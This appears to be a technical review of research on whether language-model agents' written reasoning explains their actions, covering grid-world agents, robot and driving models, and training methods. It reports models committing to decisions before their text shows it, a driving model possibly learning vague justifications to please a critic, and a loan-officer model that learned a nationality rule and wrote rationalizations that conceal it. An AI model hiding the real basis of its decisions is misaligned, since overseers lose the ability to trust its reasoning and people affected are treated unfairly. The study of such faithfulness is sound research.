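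Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had already tested the same model in similar grids. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The agent had the whole grid in its input, so this looks like a fault in what it favours.

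Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs from its activations, first at the last three tokens of the prompt and then at the last three tokens of the reasoning. For each estimate, they trained three decoders to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They combined the decoders' outputs into a probability for each of the 142 states.

They also asked the model up to 38 direct questions, such as whether the cell to the agent's left was a wall. The model answered these in separate runs, so its answers may rely on computation it didn't do when choosing a move.

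To estimate what the agent favours, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to values. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s_a$, the method assumes that

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(s_{a'})}},$$

where $g$ is the value of a state, computed from the activations. A program adjusts $g$ to make the agent's recorded moves as probable as possible.

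### The belief-action gap

Let $b(s)$ be the decoded probability of state $s$, and let $Q(s,a) = g(s_a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there. For the action $a$ that the agent takes, Okcu and colleagues define

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a') - \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

$$I = \sum_s b(s) \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \max_{a'} \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a').$$

The belief-action gap $R$ is the value the agent gives up by not taking the action that looks best given its belief. The value of perfect information $I$ is what the agent could gain by learning the true state before choosing.

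Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.7 to one state and 0.3 to another. Action A is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and action B is worth the reverse. The expected values are then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the agent picks B, $R = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. An agent that knew the state would always get 1, so $I = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. Better perception could recover the 0.3. The 0.4 comes from a poor choice, because the agent's belief already favoured A.

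The table gives the averages over all 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the researchers made the model choose a move directly after the prompt.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss $R + I$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

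After reasoning, the agent's moves agreed better with its decoded belief, but the decoded belief was less accurate. In states absent from the decoders' training data, the decoded position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. It was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after.

Arghal and colleagues found that as the agent reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, while a decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. By the end, those activations seem to carry more about the move and less about the map. The agent probably doesn't lose track of where it is, since the grid is still in its input and its answers to direct questions stay about equally accurate as it reasons.

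The values are the weakest part of the measurement. In states it was not trained on, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, where random guessing would get 25%. Part of $R$ may therefore reflect a poor value model rather than an inconsistent agent. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale. Still, the gap was smaller after reasoning at every setting they tried for how strongly values determine choices.

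In a separate grid with four rooms, training the value model on the best moves instead of the agent's own raised its accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contained enough information to rank the moves well, even where the agent chose badly. The best moves are also more regular than the agent's, so they are easier to learn.

### Correct answers and wrong moves

Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the agent chose to walk into a wall. Each time, the model correctly answered that this direction was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common the fault is, but they resemble Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that a model could identify a locked file and still move it.

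Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found the same kind of contradiction within a single piece of reasoning. They gave Gemma 2 27B a row of buttons with unknown payouts. They told it to compute a score for each button, including a bonus for buttons it had rarely tried, and then press the one with the highest score. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Someone who read only the calculation would usually have predicted the wrong button.

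Other mistakes may come from a poor map. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the agent's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the map decoded from it. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in mazes. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so an inaccurate map can make a bad move look optimal by chance. The maze figure is therefore probably more reliable.

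### The commitment point

To find out when the agent settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues cut off its reasoning at up to 80 places per decision and made it choose immediately. They did this for 1,276 decisions. If $\hat a_k$ is the most probable move at cut $k$, the commitment point is the earliest cut after which that move never changes:

$$k^{*} = \min\{k : \hat a_{k'} = \hat a_k \text{ for all } k' \ge k\}.$$

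For example, if the preferred moves at seven successive cuts are up, right, up, up, left, left and left, the agent commits at the fifth.

The median commitment point was 0.49, about halfway through the text. The preferred move changed six times on average before that point. The probability of the move the agent finally made rose gradually from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter.

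In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify the sentence in which the model stated its choice of move. The commitment point came before that sentence in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Someone reading the reasoning as it appeared would learn of the decision long after it had stabilised.

The commitment point can only be located in hindsight, because it depends on every later cut. Even when the final move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move later changed in 8.9% of cases.

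The model rarely corrected a belief when it changed its preferred move. The researchers asked it six questions throughout its reasoning, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. An answer became right or wrong in only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. However, none of the questions covered the route beyond the next cell, so a mistaken belief about the route could have caused some of these changes.

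### Changing the text and changing the activations

To test whether the reasoning affects the move, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and the opening part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, depending on how much of that reasoning was included. It assigned 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally made in the grid it was shown.

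The transplant worked even with only the first tenth of the text, before the agent has usually committed to a move. Most sentences before the commitment point describe the grid, so the transplanted text may have changed the move by giving the model a false position.

In another test, they inserted a single sentence into the agent's own reasoning, claiming without further argument that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up move to be correct. The table shows how often this made the runner-up the preferred move.

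| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

In both tests, the model had to choose immediately after the altered text. In normal use it would have gone on reasoning and might have noticed the mistake, so these figures don't show how often a false sentence would lead to a wrong move.

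A decoder could predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others from its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on text length. The researchers then edited these activations. Pushing them in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as a random push of equal size. Replacing them all with the activations from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

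This result is weaker than it may seem. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed many tool calls with edits applied while the model processed the prompt and throughout its reasoning. They left gpt-oss-20b out of those experiments because its architecture requires a different technique. Arghal and colleagues could change this model's moves only by editing all layers at once, either where it processed the grid or just before its answer. Okcu and colleagues accept that the activations they edited may still affect the move.

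### How text can steer a move without explaining it

Cutting off the agent's reasoning at the commitment point does not change its move, so the rest of the text is unnecessary for that move. However, inserting a contrary sentence late in the text can change the move, so the later text can still affect what the agent does.

Even when an agent's text can change its move, the agent's preference may have come from somewhere else, as with the key-fetching robot that favours a room before it writes an argument for it. If the agent settles on "up" halfway through its reasoning and then writes 500 tokens comparing routes, an engineer who takes the comparison as the reason for the move would be wrong about when the agent decided, and perhaps about why.

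The model usually followed the inserted sentences, even though they contained no evidence about the grid. So when an agent gives a long argument before it moves, the move named at the end may have influenced it more than the argument did.

### Predicting a coming mistake

Asking the agent direct questions may still help an engineer predict its mistakes. Okcu and colleagues examined 5,283 cuts at which the agent's preferred move was optimal. In 347 of them, the agent switched to a worse move within the next three sentences. They trained one program to predict these switches from how far the reasoning had progressed, how probable the preferred move was and how much the probabilities had just shifted. They trained a second program on the same information plus the agent's answers to the six questions.

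The predictions were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a program catches most of the mistakes with few false alarms. Random warnings would score 0.066. The program without the answers scored 0.273 and the one with them scored 0.334, an improvement with a 95% confidence interval of 0.014 to 0.123. The interval is wide partly because the answers came from only 46 decisions.

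A warning shows an engineer where to look but not what is wrong. The answers, like the injected messages in DaxDucks, could help the engineer tell a mistaken belief from a failure to act on a correct one. Because they come from a separate run, they can suggest which possibility to investigate first but can't prove the cause.

### Text written after the answer is settled

Models answering exam questions also continue to write after their answer has become predictable. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: decoding its activations, forcing it to answer at that point, and using a second language model given only the question and the reasoning text so far. If the decoder succeeds well before the second language model, the activations already contain an answer that the text doesn't yet show. The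 paper calls such reasoning performative.

To measure this, they compared how quickly the decoder and the text reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes readable from the text about as fast as from the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, a larger relative of the grid-world model, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to when an answer forms if the question is hard for the model.

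Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b itself on mathematics, logic and science. They defined commitment as the sentence that produced the largest jump in the model's confidence. On average, this sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the text, depending on the benchmark, close to the grid-world result. For another model, Gemma 4 26B, it came only 13% to 23% of the way through. The jump was usually sharp, unlike the gradual change in the grid world. However, they kept only problems where reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence, which may have favoured sharp jumps.

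They then changed some of the numbers in the model's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the commitment point and cut off the rest of the reasoning, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they left the text before that point intact and altered 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases. When they altered 50% of the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%. So even late text could change the answer if it contained enough errors, much as the inserted sentences did in the grid world.

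Signs of doubt in the text are hard to interpret. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often per step when the decoder was highly confident from start to finish. A phrase such as "wait" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. But Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often wrote such phrases after it had committed to an answer, and that they had little effect on that answer.

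A program can use a decoder to stop the model early. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. But stopping early can also keep a mistake that the model would have corrected. On one question about Python, the decoder reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2, before the model's later text identified the version as Python 3 and corrected the answer.

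### Training the extra text away

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained models to write less after committing. Their method, ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), starts by finding the first step at which a forced answer is correct, and labels every later step as unnecessary. A decoder learns to recognise such steps from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. During reinforcement learning, the program scores each response with this decoder and changes the reward $r$ to

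$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the average score is below } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer with too much unnecessary text therefore earns nothing. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.2 for programming problems and 0.5 for the other tasks.

The table compares this training with and without the filter. The rate of unnecessary text is the share of responses that the decoder flagged. For tool use, it is instead the share of planning blocks flagged in each response, averaged across responses.

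| Task | Unnecessary text, without and with filter | Final accuracy, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.6%, 0% | 77.8%, 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7%, 7.6% | 21.4%, 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7%, 46.8% | 52.9%, 55.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6%, 0.8% | 62.4%, 62.4% |

The relative reductions range from 11% to 100%, but the 100% reduction was from three flagged responses in 500 to none. The clearest effect was on programming, where final accuracy fell slightly. Parekh and Goyal also report a higher peak accuracy during programming training, 37% against 30%, but final accuracy is a better guide to the finished model. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

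Penalising length alone made the problem worse. On programming, it produced the shortest responses but raised the flagged share to 37.4%. The decoder used in training also produced these scores, so Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming responses from each version without seeing the scores. GPT-4.1 rated 73% of the filtered model's responses as faithful, compared with 49% without the filter.

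Parekh and Goyal improved a property they call temporal faithfulness, which means that the model stops writing once its answer can be extracted. They distinguish this from whether the written steps support the answer and whether those steps caused it. A model could commit to an answer for a reason it never writes down, stop immediately and still get a perfect score for temporal faithfulness.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tried to delay commitment instead of removing what follows it. During training, they force an answer at six evenly spaced points and record how often it is correct, $c_1$ to $c_6$. They then subtract a multiple of

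$$0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6$$

from the training signal. If the model is right 90% of the time at every point, the sum is 0. If its success climbs steadily from 0 to 100%, the sum is −0.7, so the response earns a bonus.

On a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1%. The share of responses in which another language model found a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the gain came from rewarding partial progress on wrong answers. When Gai and colleagues applied the method only to correct answers, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42.

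This training had a smaller effect on what the model disclosed. In a test that added misleading hints to competition mathematics problems, a model trained this way mentioned the hint in 22.2% of its responses, up from 15.2% with ordinary training.

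## Robots and vehicles that reason in text before moving

The model in the grid world only had to name one of four moves. A robot arm also has to carry out the move, so it can drop the object even when the plan is right. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Engineers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Some of these models write a short plan before each movement.

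### How a plan leads to a movement

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2.9 billion parameters that reasons in text before moving a robot arm. When told to turn on a stove, it first writes, word by word, where the stove is, that the knob needs turning, that the arm is nearby, and that it should turn the knob next. It then outputs ten steps of movement at once, each made up of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. After those ten steps, the model takes in new images and writes a new plan.

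If $V$ stands for the images, $L$ for the instruction, $R$ for the written plan and $A$ for the movement, the model computes

$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(R \mid V, L)\; P(A \mid V, L, R).$$

The movement depends on the plan $R$, but also directly on $V$ and $L$, so the model can learn to ignore the plan, as Thought Cloning's action generator could.

### Where the plans come from

Recordings of robots contain images, movements and an instruction, but no plans, so Yin and colleagues used other models to write the plans. A program picked out the frames in which the gripper opened or closed, since these often mark the end of a subtask. A large vision-language model then described each of these frames and named the next subgoal in at most 50 words. A smaller model, trained on these descriptions, annotated the frames in between. This produced 273,465 annotated frames for LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated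 household tasks.

In driving, the annotating model may even be shown what the car did next. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, gave Google's Gemini a chart of the car's speed and a camera image with the car's path over the next six seconds drawn on it. Gemini had to justify the driving from the scene, without mentioning the path or the chart. Like the Frogger network, it gave a reason for a move already made.

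As in Thought Cloning, training on such data penalises wrong words and wrong movements separately, whether or not the movement carries out the plan. Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which gave the robot a reward for completing the task and a small reward for formatting its text correctly. This training reinforces all the words and movements in a successful attempt, so it can also reinforce a plan that had no effect.

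Yin and colleagues tested the model before this second stage. It completed 96.8% of LIBERO tasks with its own plans, 96.5% with the plans removed, and 85.1% with random plans substituted. Random plans did most of their damage in LIBERO-Goal, one of the four sets of tasks, where success fell from 96.8% to 60.2%. Removing the plans therefore made little difference, but substituting wrong ones could make the model fail. A model of the same design that was never trained on plans completed 92.7%, so learning to write plans seems to have improved the network even when it wrote none, as Chen, Belkhale and colleagues found with other robots.

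After reinforcement learning, removing the plans mattered a little more in one difficult test. When Yin and colleagues changed the simulated robot's joint limits, success fell by 24.4 percentage points with plans and 27.7 without them.

### Giving a misinstructed robot the right plan

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested how much DeepThinkVLA's plans influence its actions by making the plan and the instruction disagree. They used the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. A program replaced the names of objects in a text, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The robot made 600 attempts under each of four conditions, and an attempt counted as a success only if it completed the original task.

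| Instruction | Plan the robot used | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with the objects replaced | 76.5% |
| Corrupted | Its own, written from the corrupted instruction | 11.5% |
| Corrupted | The one it writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The corrupted instruction cost the robot 85.8 percentage points. Supplying the right plan recovered 47.8 of them, and success rose on all ten tasks.

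This is causal evidence because Trinh and colleagues themselves changed only the plan between the last two conditions, which had the same corrupted instruction and starting positions. To get the right plan, they ran the model on the correct instruction and the current camera images, kept the text and discarded the movement. They then ran it again with the corrupted instruction and the saved text. The correct instruction could influence the movement only through that text. If the plan had only restated what the cameras showed, replacing it would have changed nothing.

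The text transplants in the grid world may have worked by giving the model a false position. That explanation doesn't apply to the robot, because its replacement plans described the scene in front of it.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The inserted plans had duplicate start and end markers, which contain no information about the goal but might affect performance. Trinh and colleagues also didn't test the corrupted instruction without a plan. "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains "turn on", and the stove is the only object the robot has to turn on in any of the ten tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore come from removing a misleading plan rather than supplying a good one.

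Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the right plan would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. Success was still 38 points below normal, which refuted their hypothesis that the plan, rather than the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. The recovery varied by task, from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 points for turning on the stove.

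Models differ in how closely their actions follow the plan. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which another robot model, GraspVLA, received plans that didn't match its instructions. It carried out the plan's task in 94% of trials and the instruction's task in none.

### Why the effect depends on the task

Trinh and colleagues had earlier replaced the objects in the plan, with the instruction left correct, in all four sets of LIBERO tasks.

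| Set of tasks | How the tasks differ | Success lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ten goals in one scene | 19.3 |
| Spatial | One goal, with the objects arranged differently for each task | 6.2 |
| Long | Ten goals spread over nine scenes | 4.7 |
| Object | A different scene for each task | 3.2 |

In LIBERO-Goal, the stove, bowl, wine bottle and drawers are in view for every task, so the robot can learn which of the ten goals to pursue only from language. In the other sets, the scene or the arrangement of objects nearly identifies the task, so a robot that has learned which task goes with which scene can succeed even if its plan names the wrong object. Trinh and colleagues ran their recovery test only on LIBERO-Goal, so the 47.8 points apply to tasks in which the robot needs language to identify the goal.

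A false plan's effect on the robot may also depend on whether the object it names is present. Trinh and colleagues watched five attempts at turning on the stove in which the plan named the wrong object. In the three successes, the plan named something that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket. In both failures, it named the cream cheese, which was there, and the robot moved toward it.

### Correcting the plan when the instruction is right

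Correcting DeepThinkVLA's plans did little good when the robot had received the right instruction, as is usually the case when an engineer works with one. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict, as each word appears, whether the finished plan will be correct. When the prediction is poor, their program raises the probability of words that improve it. With this correction, the accuracy of the robot's statements about whether it was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate over 1,509 attempts barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

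Karnik and colleagues also replaced the robot's plans, in a further 100 attempts per condition. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own plans, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish, and 91% both with no plan and with plans that named the opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp". All of these differences could be due to chance. Editing the plan changed the gripper commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but not in the direction the edit implied.

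They also compared the robot's stated intentions to grasp or release with what its fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise stayed within two millimetres of where they were. The 9.0% may exaggerate the mismatch, because a robot can sensibly write "grasp the bowl" several plans before its hand arrives. But when the fingers did move, they went the stated way only 37.5% of the time, which is harder to explain by this delay.

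These results are consistent with Trinh and colleagues' if the plan influences which object the robot pursues but has little effect on how it moves its hand. Trinh and colleagues also corrupted the plan in other ways, such as shuffling its sentences and reversing its direction words, but none did as much damage as replacing the objects. The model can also get the goal from the instruction if the instruction is correct. Karnik and colleagues' 100 attempts were too few to reliably detect a drop of three to six points, which is what replacing objects caused outside LIBERO-Goal.

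Karnik and colleagues got a different result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When they replaced this with text about the arrow, the planned path slowed to a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, correcting the text as the model wrote it cut the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. The model itself was unchanged, so the improvement came from the corrected text. Over all 888 drives, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

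### Choosing a movement that matches the plan

If a robot's plans are usually right but its movements are often wrong, another option is to keep the written plan and check the movement. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed such a check in *Do What You Say*. Wu also led the work on the robot that chose between described outcomes.

They define the gap between plan and movement by its physical result. If the robot writes plan $z_t$ and its cameras then record observations $o_t$ to $o_{t+H}$, they want to maximise

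$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(z_t,\, o_{t:t+H})\big],$$

where $R$ measures whether the observations fulfil the plan. For example, a robot might plan to pick up the soup and then pick up the cream cheese. This is close to correlational faithfulness, but it also counts clumsiness. A robot that reaches for the soup because of its plan and then drops it has failed by this definition, even though the plan caused the movement.

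The check runs each time the robot has written a new plan:

1. The model proposes ten movements, each lasting until it would write its next plan.
2. A simulator plays out all ten.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, looks at images from before and after each movement and judges whether it fulfilled the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first movement that GPT-4o approves.

The table gives success rates for models trained on the largest of three sets of demonstrations.

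| Test | No plans | Plans, no check | Plans with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Added or replaced objects | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The check helped most when the robot's movements were unreliable but at least one of the ten movements it proposed was good. With the smallest set of demonstrations, the robot seldom proposed a movement that would work, so the check did not help. The robot completed 18% of the new combinations without the check and 16% with it.

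Part of the benefit may have come from trying out movements in a simulator first rather than from the plan. None of the systems that Wu and colleagues used for comparison could do this. A fairer comparison would give another robot the same simulator and have GPT-4o judge each result against the original instruction. The simulator was also an exact copy of the test environment. A real robot would need a learned world model, whose errors could lead GPT-4o to approve a movement that then fails.

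The check also lets the plan influence behaviour, which it may not have done before, because the plan now determines which movement GPT-4o approves. If the plan names the wrong object, the robot will choose the movement that best reaches that object. The rejected movements could be as useful for diagnosis as the approved one. If all ten movements fail to fulfil a sensible plan, an engineer knows to look at motor control.

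### Rewarding consistency in a driving model

Foutter and colleagues put a similar check into training and extended it to the text itself. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. Their critic, called Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

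- the camera image and the scene description,
- the scene description and the justification,
- the justification and the manoeuvre,
- the manoeuvre and the path, and
- the justification and the path.

The critic was trained on 40,000 examples labelled by Gemini, half of which contained deliberately introduced mismatches. On 100 examples that people also labelled, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The critic, a much smaller model than Gemini, had a balanced accuracy of 87% when measured against Gemini's labels on new examples.

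During reinforcement learning, the driving model's reward was

$$r = -d + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $d$ is the average distance between its path and the one a human driver took, $P_e$ is the critic's probability for link $e$, and the last term rewards correct formatting. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.01, the sum falls to about −5, so a single bad link can outweigh four good ones.

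Foutter and colleagues then had Gemini judge all five links on about 20,000 new scenes from Germany.

| Reward used in training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to a reference answer | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's main improvements in faithfulness, 4% and 18%, are the percentage-point differences between the last row and the two above it. On new scenes from the United States, where the training data came from, the differences were 2.4 and 17.4 points.

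To test rare situations, Foutter and colleagues took 66 of the German scenes and used an image model to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a fallen cyclist. They used Gemini to judge whether the text and the path each responded properly, and whether the two responses fitted together. The responses fitted together in 7.6% of scenes (about five) for the model trained with Pinocchio and 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. This is the reported 1.6-fold improvement, but the counts are too small to show that one model is more responsive than the other.

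### Faithfulness or well-formed text?

Two of the critic's five links compare what the model wrote with the path it was about to take, so they measure a form of correlational faithfulness. Pinocchio's advantage over the reference-answer reward came mainly from these two links. The justification matched the path in 71.1% of cases for Pinocchio and 64.8% for the reference-answer reward. The reference-answer reward did better on the links from image to description and from description to justification.

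A scene description that matches the image is true, but it may not be faithful to what caused the car's behaviour. Suppose a car brakes because it wrongly places a van from the next lane in its own, and its text describes a van blocking the lane. The description is false, but it gives the real reason the car braked and would lead an engineer to the fault. Pinocchio would penalise it. That penalty could lead the model to perceive the road more accurately, or to describe the van correctly while still braking for it.

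The critic can also reward vague justifications. Gemini's labelling instructions counted a justification as consistent with the path if it made no specific claim about the car's movement, so "Proceed with care" would pass with almost any path. Scoring how specific the justifications were before and after training would show whether they became vaguer.

Gemini also wrote the texts the driving model learned from, labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results. Gemini's agreement with people is reassuring, but a model trained this way may partly be learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

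Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their five checks don't establish causal faithfulness, because a model could pass them all while computing its path directly from the camera image. They describe a test that would settle the question, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" and seeing whether the car turns, but consider it impractical as a training objective.

The hazard test changes the image rather than the text, so it cannot substitute for a test that changes the text. A fallen cyclist could affect the path and the text separately, and the results suggest that this happens. In the model trained with Pinocchio, the path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of the 66 scenes and the text in only 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the path responded properly when the text did not.

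One of the rival rewards came closer to a causal test. It was higher when the model assigned its own path a higher probability after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. The model trained this way passed all five checks in 43.9% of cases, barely more than the 43.4% for a model trained on path accuracy alone. Rewarding a model for relying on its text may therefore do little to make that text consistent.

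### Which faults the text can locate

The text is most useful for diagnosing faults in what the robot is trying to do. Suppose a robot told to fetch the soup brings the cream cheese. If its plan named the cream cheese, it probably misread the instruction or misidentified the objects. If the plan named the soup, the fault was probably in turning the plan into a movement. The engineer can check by correcting the plan and running the robot again, much as with an injected message in DaxDucks. The same method works for a wrong goal, such as opening a drawer that is already open, or for a misread traffic signal, as with the yellow arrow.

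This approach is less reliable for grip and contact. Karnik and colleagues measured how often different kinds of statement in DeepThinkVLA's plans were correct:

| What the statement is about | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which object it is | 94.4% |
| Where things are | 82.2% |
| Whether the robot is holding something | 69.3% |
| What the robot should do next | 68.8% |

The researchers had selected scenes in which the model's repeated attempts at a plan contradicted each other, so its plans are probably more accurate in ordinary use. Even so, the robot was much better at naming an object than at telling whether it was holding one. In one case it reported holding a coffee pot when its gripper was empty.

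The model has little information to help it do better. DeepThinkVLA works from camera images and receives no readings from the robot's joints. Yin and colleagues also told the model that wrote the training plans not to state whether the previous step had succeeded or failed, so DeepThinkVLA had few examples of sentences like "the bowl slipped". An outside observer with the same images has similar trouble. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, especially when something blocked the view.

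Timing faults are also hard to find because a written plan may not specify when to act. One of DeepThinkVLA's plans covers ten steps of movement but doesn't specify at which step the gripper should close. "Slow down for the cyclist" fits both braking now and braking two seconds too late. In one of Foutter and colleagues' hazard scenes, a model trained only on path accuracy generated text stating that it should slow down, then planned a path that sped up. An engineer could spot that contradiction by comparing the text with the speed chart, but would have to look for its cause in the part of the network that produces the path.

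## Models that learn a rule by reinforcement and do not state it

Foutter and colleagues rewarded their driving model partly for what it wrote. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model only for its final answer, so the model can write any reasoning that leads to a correct one. Hiding a learned rule earns no extra reward, and stating it might help the model apply it. In *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of loan decisions, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would state the rule it had learned.

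### A loan officer that sorts applicants by nationality

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. A program generated applicants for a $5,000 loan, choosing their age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses at random. The researchers prompted the model to act as a loan officer, judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning, and then recommend approval or rejection. But they rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, regardless of their other details.

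A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points. Proper formatting and a valid answer each earned up to half a point. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations followed the rule about 99.5% of the time. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response mentioned nationality and whether it used nationality to justify the recommendation. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually where the model was restating the application. The model never gave nationality as a reason. Training the model to favour Americans instead of Canadians produced essentially the same results.

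One pair of applications, from a Canadian and an American, shows what the model wrote instead of stating the rule. Both describe a 65-year-old male administrator with a bachelor's degree who spends $1,090 a year more than he earns. The model called the Canadian's deficit a minor concern and praised his stable job, but wrote that the American's equal deficit suggested financial strain and that he might soon retire. An engineer who read only the American's rejection might waste a long time studying how the model weighs deficits.

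To test whether the written reasoning affected the decision, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality. They switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the original reasoning, and had the model choose again. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the reasoning even when the new nationality called for the opposite answer. By Roy and colleagues' definition, this is high causal faithfulness. Yet the reasoning omits nationality, which determines whether the model describes a deficit as small or serious, and that description then determines the recommendation.

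A reader of the post suggested that the model decides based on the nationality before it writes, then uses its own argument as a convenient record of that decision. Arditi agreed, and ran another test that let the model add to the old reasoning before choosing. The share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%, so the added reasoning sometimes led the model back to the answer the new nationality required.

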